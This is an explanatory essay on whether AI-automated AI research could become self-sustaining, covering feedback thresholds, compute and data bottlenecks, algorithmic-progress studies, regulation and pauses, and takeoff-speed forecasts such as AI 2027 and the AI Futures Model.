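A laboratory could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose that without AI's help, research productivity would halve every year, that an improvement takes six months to benefit the next round of research, and that the reproduction number is 1.05. By Burtsev's formula, the effect of a small extra gain in ability would take about 27 years to double, so progress on benchmarks would look ordinary.

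More staff and chips would shorten that time, but only up to a point. An extra gain cannot multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle, however fast the research between cycles becomes. If that number is R and the delay is τ, the maximum growth rate is ln(R)/τ. Doubling takes at least one cycle if R is 2, and at least 14 cycles if R is 1.05, which is about seven years if each cycle lasts six months. Once a laboratory is close to this limit, shortening the cycle from six months to three would help more than doubling its staff. The chain reaction in Fermi's pile grew quickly just above its threshold only because its generations were so short.

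Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. For example, an improvement at either of two laboratories might lead to 0.7 as much further improvement there and 0.4 as much at the other. Each laboratory would be below the threshold by itself, but together they would produce 1.1 units of further improvement for every unit. Improvements can spread through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs, so an assessment of a single company could miss a feedback loop across the industry.

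Separate feedback loops inside one company can also add up. In an extended model by Cunningham and colleagues, better AI brings in money that buys more chips and data, which improve AI further. This loop could help push the combined feedback past the threshold, though the economists expect it to be slower than the loop through better algorithms.

Burtsev's model shows what to measure, but it cannot yet show where any real laboratory stands, because there are no direct estimates of the benefit to research, the fraction that survives, or the rate at which research becomes harder. The dates in his scenarios depend on values he chose to illustrate different outcomes.

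### What a doubled pace can show

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. Suppose the product of the economists' three factors is 0.5. Each initial unit of progress then leads to two in total, counting itself, as each outside neutron does in a nuclear pile with a k of 0.5. If staff and computing power keep growing at their former rates and the product stays at 0.5, progress eventually settles at twice its old pace.

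In general, the pace settles at 1/(1 − x) times the old one, where x is the product. A threefold speed-up, which METR said would not surprise it, requires a product of only 0.67. The economists' figure of 0.56 would give a speed-up of about 2.3 times, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, though the inputs are so uncertain that the agreement may be luck. None of these speed-ups would be self-sustaining, because progress would slow again if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

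A loop above the threshold would also pass through a twofold speed-up on its way to larger ones. At that moment, an observer could not tell it apart from a loop about to level off by looking at the pace alone. Burtsev argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying feedback. In one of his scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the time to reach a chosen high level of ability from 24 years to about 21.

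Whether faster research becomes self-sustaining depends on how much the next improvement in AI will add to research, whereas a speed-up reflects everything that earlier improvements have added. A company whose AI has made research ten times as productive is below the threshold if its next model adds almost nothing. Another company could be above the threshold after a total gain of only 50 percent, because its newest model added a great deal.

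A company could test the condition more directly by giving successive AI models to similar research teams with the same number of staff and chips, and measuring how much more each team achieves. It would also have to measure how much harder progress had become in the meantime. METR's doubling cannot replace this test because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period it covers.

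## What could slow or stop the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a feedback loop can drop back below its threshold if one of its links weakens. Most proposed limits work this way. As AI supplies more research labour, progress comes to depend on something that labour cannot easily replace.

### Computing power for experiments

Suppose a team's chips can run ten experiments a week, one of which leads to an improvement. If extra researchers only add ideas to the queue, the team still finds one improvement a week. But if they can identify half the ideas as failures before testing them, or get the same answers with half the computing power, the team finds two improvements a week with the same chips.

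Economists call labour and computing power complements if a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve, and substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses a standard formula for this:

pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is research labour, both equal to 1 at today's level. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with computing power fixed, as it is in the table, the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's, however many researchers the company adds. The table's first column expresses ρ as the elasticity of substitution, the form economists usually estimate. It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

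| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 10,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 times | 5.3 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 times | 36 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |

Epoch AI drew on a study of American manufacturing that estimated ρ, a measure of how easily capital and labor substitute for each other, at about −0.4. If AI research is similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make progress only about six times as fast. Progress would then slow, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

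In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI companies themselves, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The ratio of computing power to staff changed by about 2.6 percent for each one percent change in relative prices, an elasticity that makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

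The second version of the analysis assumes that useful experiments have to keep pace with the size of a company's largest AI models. Such experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper, because the AI models grew so quickly. The estimated elasticity of substitution in this version is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make the inputs perfect complements, so adding researchers without more large experiments would achieve nothing.

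Neither estimate is reliable. The companies don't publish their research computing power, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of their training computing power, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, even though it is one of the two inputs under study. In the first version, calculating the price of computing power differently lowers the elasticity from 2.6 to 0.89, which makes the inputs complements. Even an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling in Davidson's formula at about 300 times today's pace, so complements can still allow a very large acceleration.

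Davidson doubts that the figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. The studies behind them typically covered cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measured the effect of having more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one.

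Davidson also argues that experiments, rather than computing power, are the scarce input. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that for ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so experiments of nearly that size have become scarcer, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

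This reply is weaker for any single company. A company that spends a hundred times as much on its largest model can also spend a hundred times as much on tests, so it can run as many tests as before of the same size relative to that model. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models.

Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible. He concludes that limited computing power would probably not block an intelligence explosion in its early stages. By his formula, however, it could slow progress quite early. With a thousand times the labour, progress is about 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could bring a gain equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute in under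 a year, and calls these numbers very tentative.

A fixed supply of computing power can also weaken the feedback without imposing a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that about two thirds of AI research spending goes to computing power. If ρ is 0 and the number of chips is fixed, adding AI researchers increases only the input that accounts for the remaining third, which divides the return to research by three. Their central estimate of the return for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, below the threshold of 1, though the top of the range stays just above 1. Tadepalli's simulations met the conditions for acceleration about half the time, but the model omits this limit.

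Ho and Whitfill think that better statistics on past research can add little, and propose experiments instead. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much each improves an algorithm. It could also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though this would require some very expensive runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers to make such trials cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

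### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Computing power may also determine how much a better algorithm helps. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which improvements produced this gain.

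Researchers took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they made the model about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network common before the Transformer. The separate gains multiply to almost 22, so the improvements partly overlapped. The total rose to about 76 when the researchers included published estimates for several improvements they could not test.

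Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 350 times for an early Transformer. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies efficiency by another 3.7 at that scale. These two changes account for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

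The seemingly steady progress from new ideas may come largely from one idea, the Transformer, which became more valuable as companies bought more chips. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model researchers use as the baseline. A "mixture of experts" is a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text, which makes it about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any size. As training budgets grow, its efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year when researchers compare it with an LSTM, an older type of network, but not at all when they compare it with an ordinary Transformer.

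If the benefits of future algorithms depend on training compute, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could find better methods and gain little from them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless training compute also increases. The best methods can also be hard to recognise in small tests, since their advantage may appear only in large runs.

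These results come from small models, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that the exact factors are sensitive to how LSTMs perform at larger sizes. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important. Ho and colleagues had considered the same kind of scale effect and found it negligible in their historical data. But larger models also tended to be newer, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger budgets. Controlled experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues are better suited to that question, even though theirs were small.

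The best reply is that researchers may have found algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems with fixed computing power might instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, and past progress is a poor guide because the leading companies had little reason to look for them.

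### Data and experience of the world

Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Cunningham and colleagues quote Beren Millidge's 2025 claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, a company with millions of AI researchers could still run short of training data for its models.

For initial training up to 2023, the evidence for Millidge's claim that most of the gains came from better data is weak. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360 without counting better data, compared with the 22,000 that Ho's group had estimated. Even if data explained the entire remaining factor of 6.5, it would make up only about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency,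 though the creators of one newer collection claimed a tenfold gain. Millidge's claim may fit later training better, since companies now spend heavily on data for that stage and neither study measured its effect.

AI can remove poor text from the data used for initial training, though this seems to be a one-time gain, because a company cannot remove the same bad pages twice. For later training, AI can write new exercises and the environments in which a model practises. This works best when a computer can check the answers. For example, an AI system can write a programming problem and a set of tests, attempt the problem a thousand times, and keep the attempts that pass.

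The same method fails when only the outside world can supply the answer. A model can write a thousand business plans overnight, but learning which would work requires customers and time. A company that trained its AI only on exercises made by other AI could raise the AI's scores without making it better at such work. Customers' use of AI products provides some of the missing experience, and the revenue from those products can pay for more. AI systems could also become able to learn more from each example. Cunningham and colleagues note that Ho's group attributes most algorithmic progress to such improvements, which would make a data shortage less likely.

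### When the easy gains run out

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. In their model, AI agents quickly find the easy gains, and further searching then yields very little. METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun is consistent with this model, since the agents' progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but this part of the feedback weakens if the additional researchers mostly try the same ideas. More capable models might find improvements that earlier ones missed, as newer models did to a small extent in the speedrun, so the next model may not plateau at the same point. The self-sustaining loop would then depend on making AI researchers better rather than more numerous.

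AI may also improve some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two parts that each take 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only the second. Making that part ten times as efficient lowers the total from 100 to 55. Another tenfold improvement lowers it only to 50.5. Progress may speed up while the second part still takes a large share of the resources, but it then stalls unless AI learns to improve the first part too.

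Improvement in a part of training can also have a natural limit. If a program uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that. The economists expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. Yet in Gundlach's reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers alone accounts for 72 percent of the progress. The many small improvements, which resemble what AI agents now find, together contributed much less.

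An acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI's ability to improve algorithms growing faster than its other abilities. For example, if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took half as long as the one before but added only half as much to an AI system's ability to run a business, efficiency would accelerate without limit while business ability rose at a constant speed. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. A narrow acceleration could still broaden, because a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for AI to learn on the job from very few examples.

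### Revenue, better chips and wider automation

Nearly all of these limits apply to a company with a fixed supply of chips, but AI can also help pay for more chips and improve them. Besides the software feedback loop, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them.

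*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in a model of the whole economy. Research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough to do so alone.

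One simulation assumes that AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Because full automation of software research is assumed, the result is not a forecast for 2032. The result also depends on economic output turning into more research. It can hold despite shortages of other inputs if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough, but people who expect human judgement or physical work to limit progress doubt that it will.

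The loop through revenue could greatly affect the calculation for AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite AI revenue growing about threefold a year, while the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year. If greater ability caused all of that revenue growth, each point would raise revenue by about 8 percent. On their estimate of how ability responds to training compute, a company that spends one percent more revenue on one percent more training compute would gain about 0.065 points. That would bring in another 0.5 percent of revenue, so the loop would have a strength of about 0.5. The economists' extended model adds this to the loop through algorithms, which had a strength of about 0.56 on their figures, so the two together would slightly exceed the threshold of 1.

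That sum is probably too high. Revenue also grows because more customers discover what existing systems can do, and the estimate of 0.56 relied on a staff survey that the economists distrust. AI companies currently pay for most of their expansion with investors' money, so their spending depends on expectations as well as sales. The revenue loop is also slow, since a company has to win customers, order chips and wait for buildings and power. But because of this loop, AI progress as a whole might sustain an acceleration even if software alone cannot.

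### Power, money and politics

A shortage of electricity could slow the feedback, because more revenue cannot immediately increase the supply. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 400. Chips are becoming more efficient, but growth on that scale would still require many new power stations and transmission lines.

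Spending faces a similar limit. If the industry spent 1 percent of the world's output on AI and tripled that share every year, it would need 81 percent after four years. Long before then, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy. Growth in computing power would then slow unless AI made the economy grow much faster, as it does in the model of Davidson and his co-authors.

Citing The Economist, Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Governments can also restrict the training or release of new models, and a delayed release leaves less revenue for the next round of chips.

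How well regulation could slow the feedback depends on which of the earlier limits are real. Eth and Davidson warn in their report for Forethought that most proposed rules rely on tracking chips or on thresholds of training compute. If software can improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips, a system trained below the legal threshold could soon match systems that once needed compute far above it. But if the best algorithms help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, limits on chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

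AI companies can also choose to pause training. A pause stops the company's own feedback loop until training resumes, though staff can keep developing ideas to try afterwards, and competitors may continue. How a pause affects competitors depends on how much the companies learn from one another. In Burtsev's example of two laboratories that can pass the threshold only together, a pause at one would leave the other below it. If the second laboratory could pass the threshold alone, the pause would only slow it down.

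### Limits already visible in late 2026

The clearest limit in late 2026 was the plateau that AI agents reached in the NanoGPT speedrun, though it may not apply to research where more easy gains remain.

Computing power for experiments was expensive, but there is no good evidence that it had set a ceiling on progress. Epoch AI estimated that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest into experiments. Companies would be unlikely to spend so much on experiments if more thinking could easily replace them. But they also kept hiring researchers and running more AI agents, which would make little sense if extra labour had stopped helping.

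Data centre cancellations delayed particular projects, but the world's computing capacity kept growing. Outsiders cannot tell whether data has become scarce, because AI companies publish almost nothing about their spending on data. METR, which saw confidential evidence from Anthropic, found no clear limit that would end the company's acceleration within 12 months.

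## How fast and how far a takeoff could go

Even if none of these limits stops the feedback early, AI progress could follow very different curves. The simplest way to compare them is by how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes relative to the one before. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips and never duplicate one another's work. If r, the return to research, is 2, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as much work as the last, but twice as many AI researchers do that work, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, so twice as many researchers need twice as long.

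In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first one takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to 16 times the efficiency | Time to about 1,000 times | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 45 months | 256 years | none |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 30 months | none |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 10.2 months | 18.8 months | after 27.5 months |
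| 2 | 0.71 times | 7.7 months | 9.9 months | after 10.2 months |
| 4 | 0.59 times | 6.5 months | 7.4 months | after 7.4 months |

With an r of 2, the doublings take 3 months, 2.1 months, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into about ten months. The curve has a vertical asymptote at that point, so efficiency passes every finite level before then. With an r of 0.5, efficiency rises in a straight line, so its percentage growth rate falls over time.

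These differences take time to show. With an r of 2, a sixteenfold gain comes only about four months sooner than with an r of 1, and noisy measurements could easily hide that gap.

No real process can follow the r = 2 curve to its end. Efficiency rises a thousandfold in the first 9.9 months and another thousandfold in the next nine days, then reaches infinity about seven hours later. Nobody can train and test a new AI system that quickly, and no program can run on zero computing power. The curve could still describe the first nine or ten months well, and that is long enough for an enormous change.

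### Fast growth without an asymptote

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published in August, the philosopher Toby Ord asks what it takes to produce an asymptote. He starts from a formula common in models of AI research:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A simple model of takeoff is dA/dt = kA^p, where A is some measure of AI's ability or efficiency and k and p are constants. If p is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If p is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kt). If p is greater than 1, A grows in proportion to 1/(t* − t)^(1/(p − 1)) and approaches infinity as t approaches the finite date t*.

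This exponent, which Ord calls r, differs from the return to research. In Jones's equation, the exponent is 1 + λ − β and the return to research is λ/β. Both equal 1 when growth is exponential, so they are easy to confuse. With no duplicated effort, a return of 2 corresponds to an exponent of 1.5, and a return of 0.5 to an exponent of 0. Using 2 as the exponent in the example above would put the asymptote at six months instead of ten.

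With this formula, all growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote, but Ord shows that this isn't true of every formula. If the speed of progress is proportional to A × log A, A grows as a double exponential. It might double once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The growth rate rises without limit, but A is finite at every date. Progress could follow this formula if each AI researcher's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, perhaps because they benefit a little from one another's discoveries. Ord admits that few formulas of this type lie between exponential growth and an asymptote, and that duplicated effort or ideas becoming harder to find could easily change the result.

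### The time around the loop

Ord's main argument is that improvements to AI come in steps, and each step takes time. He calls the time that one pass through the feedback loop takes the generation time, as physicists do for a nuclear chain reaction. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote, however large the steps become.

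An asymptote therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total still grows without limit. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. The gain per generation then doesn't need to grow, as long as the gains add up to more than any finite amount.

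Ord illustrates this with an idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that speed up their own computers. Each doubling of speed would halve the time needed for the next one, so if the first took two years, speed would grow without limit as the four-year mark approached.

The minimum length of a generation depends on the improvement. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing method, to months for better initial training, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. He expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly if the model itself stays the same. Larger improvements usually require experiments, a training run and tests of the new model. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson considered whether months of training would prevent a runaway loop, but found possible workarounds.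 For example, AI systems might make each training run faster than the last. Ord thinks such savings would eventually reach a limit.

A minimum generation time would not necessarily make a takeoff slow. If no doubling can take less than a month in the example with an r of 2, growth settles at one doubling a month, and the thousandfold gain takes 13.7 months instead of 9.9. Burtsev's model has the same kind of limit, with the delay between cycles capping the growth rate. But the cap rises if each cycle achieves more. Four cycles of three months each, with gains of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times, would multiply ability by ten billion in a year.

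Ord thinks growth could plausibly go through several phases. It would be exponential at first, driven by human researchers, and would then speed up as AI shortened the generation time. Once that time reached its minimum, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until ability approached a ceiling. He warns that progress could be dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve never changed, since a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

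Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote, because an asymptote depends on the whole curve. This also applies to the economists' test of whether the combined feedback exceeds 1, although he still counts such measurements as some evidence. He suggests that governments require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

How fast and how far a takeoff appears to go also depends on the measure. Efficiency could rise very quickly while AI stays poor at work that no program can score. A system with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long they were, but it might still be unable to learn on the job.

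### How many years of progress in one year

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how much software improvements alone could speed up AI progress once AI has fully automated AI research. The estimate depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to software research (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The paper gives a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of ordinary AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years would.

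Ordinary progress here includes the gains from larger training runs, so software has to make up for those as well. According to *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), Davidson calculates that three years of ordinary progress corresponds to a roughly 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, ten years corresponds to an increase of between ten billion and about 20 trillion times.

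Whether software can improve that much is very uncertain. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, assumed by default that efficiency could rise at most 10,000-fold from its level in early 2025. That equals three or four years of progress at the ordinary pace, and developers have already made some of that progress. An older model by Davidson allowed for a trillionfold increase, or nine to twelve years of progress. Under the lower limit, the ten-year outcome is impossible whatever the value of r.

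Davidson and Houlden based their own range for the ceiling on interviews about how AI might become more efficient than the human brain and how large those gains could be. They then had others review the answers. Replying to a reader, one of them agreed that the estimate was especially speculative and that the paper should have used a much wider range, with more probability on very large explosions. If the range also extended further down, small explosions would become more likely too.

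A takeoff could also stop well below any physical limit. Ord mentions that even the best possible neural network may be far less capable than some other design, and that AI systems may lack training data on many subjects.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote their forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario of the coming years released in April 2025. They divided the takeoff into milestones and estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next with a fixed supply of chips. They then estimated how much the AI at each milestone would speed up that work.

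| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software progress | Human-only time to the next milestone | Forecast time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best engineer at coding for AI research, but faster and in many copies | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best researcher at all AI research, but faster and in many copies | 25 times | 19 years | 0.3 years |
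| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research vastly better than any human | 250 times | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task vastly better than any human | 2,000 times | – | – |

Research that would take humans 19 years takes about 0.3 years if AI's speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for the whole takeoff, from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence, was about a year. Their 80 percent interval for its end ran from June 2027 to after 2100, so they gave more than a 10 percent chance that better software alone would not produce superintelligence this century.

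The speed-ups rest largely on judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would code about 100 times as fast, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results. They multiplied rough estimates for better use of chips, smaller experiments and fewer wasted runs to get a speed-up of 5.8, and chose 5. The same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and chose 25, based mostly on small surveys, including an informal poll of six AI safety researchers and a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

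The human-only times are just as sensitive. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the 19-year figure on the assumption that it takes ten years of research to build an AI as good as a typical company researcher, and five more to match the best one. If the second step took ten years instead of five, the 19-year figure would rise to 60, and the forecast time for that stage would rise from 0.3 years to nearly a year. Three professional forecasters they consulted also estimated about a year for that stage. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuition because there was too little evidence to do otherwise.

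Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree with Davidson mainly about r. Their assumptions imply a value of about 4, compared with his estimate of 1.2. He mostly measured how much less computing power new methods need to match an old model, and doubled the result to allow for new abilities. They would rather measure how much more computing power old methods would need to match a new model. That number could be far larger, or even infinite. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without ever playing as well as the best programs.

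The previous section's comparison of Transformers with LSTMs partly supports this forecast, since LSTMs fell further behind as models grew. But they fell behind because training budgets grew, and the forecast assumes that budgets don't grow.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also answer the objection from Amdahl's law, that the slowest part of research limits the rest. They argue that progress depends on the value of each experiment as much as on the number of experiments. If AI chose experiments that were three times as valuable, progress would be three times as fast even if each experiment took as long as before.

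AI currently speeds up AI progress less than the forecast expects at its first step, the superhuman coder. METR's estimates for October 2026 imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If half of that progress would normally come from training compute, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, AI had made software progress about 2.4 times as fast. The forecast expects a superhuman coder to make it 5 times as fast.

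### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to this forecast, covers both the arrival of advanced AI and the takeoff. Its first stage is the automation of coding, which ends with an "automated coder". The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

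After that, the pace depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and of learning from the results. Better coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Once AI's taste matches the best human researcher's, AI can do all the research without people.

The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve a "taste-only singularity." Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, which leads to AI with even better taste. If taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even without new chips. Otherwise the acceleration can fade until the company gets more computing power. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes no takeoff forecast, because it treats taste and software engineering as a single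 skill.

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 percent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance in under three. His own probabilities were 30 and 60 percent. He raised the second figure more because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy, which take longer to matter. Takeoff looks somewhat slower here than in the earlier forecast, which had a median of one year, though the two forecasts start from slightly different milestones and treat computing power differently. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on dates.

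According to the AI Futures Project, only some of the model's settings are based on data, and the rest are guesses. Taste is also hard to extrapolate from present systems. In 2026 it was one of their weakest skills, as the two rejected conference papers showed, and few tests measure how fast it is improving.

### From a few months of progress to many years

Efficiency has normally doubled about every nine months. Suppose that full automation halves the time for the next doubling, to four and a half months, and that r is 0.5. The doubling after that takes the usual nine months, so the company gains only a four-and-a-half-month lead. If automation instead makes the first doubling eight times as fast, the company achieves three doublings in about eight months before returning to the usual pace. Not counting any gains from new chips, efficiency rises about twelvefold in the first year, which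 is roughly one year of ordinary progress on Davidson's measure.

With the same eightfold start and an r of 1, efficiency rises about 1,600-fold in a year, about as much as in three years of ordinary progress. A higher r adds little if each research cycle takes a month and at most doubles efficiency. Under those limits, an r of 1.2 raises efficiency nearly 4,000-fold.

If the minimum cycle is a week and software has enough room to improve, an r of 1.2 gives a gain of about a billion-fold, or seven to nine years of ordinary progress. If software can improve only 10,000-fold, its progress stops at three or four years' worth. For a takeoff to compress many years of progress into one, r must therefore be above 1, software must still have a great deal of room to improve, and AI must either complete each research cycle very quickly or gain far more from each one than human researchers do.

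## What thresholds mean for AI timelines

If there is a threshold on the way, forecasting when AI will far exceed people requires estimating how long AI will take to reach the threshold and how fast it will improve afterwards. Past trends help with the first estimate but much less with the second, because nobody has yet observed AI research running without people, and small differences in the return to research have large effects on the speed of improvement.

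### From a work week to a work year

METR's time horizon gives the simplest estimate of the wait. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. A work year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, so the horizon has to double 5.6 times to reach that length. At the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 20 months, until May 2028. In earlier years the horizon doubled about every seven months, as Chan and colleagues note, and at that rate it would take 40 months, until about the end of 2029.

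Chan's group published a similar extrapolation on 28 September 2026, writing that recent trends, tentatively extended, suggest AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. All of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

The date depends more on the choice of tasks than on the exact starting figure. If Astra's true horizon on METR's tasks is 20 hours, a work-year horizon is only one doubling further away. But OpenAI's October data on its own research tasks imply a horizon of about 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. From there, a work-year horizon is almost ten doublings away, which moves the date to late 2030.

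The trend may also not be a steady exponential. Suppose each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. The horizon then reaches a work year after 16 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, which the AI Futures Project published in August, calls this uncertainty a major weakness of forecasting from time horizons, because people disagree strongly about whether the trend bends upwards, so their predictions differ vastly.

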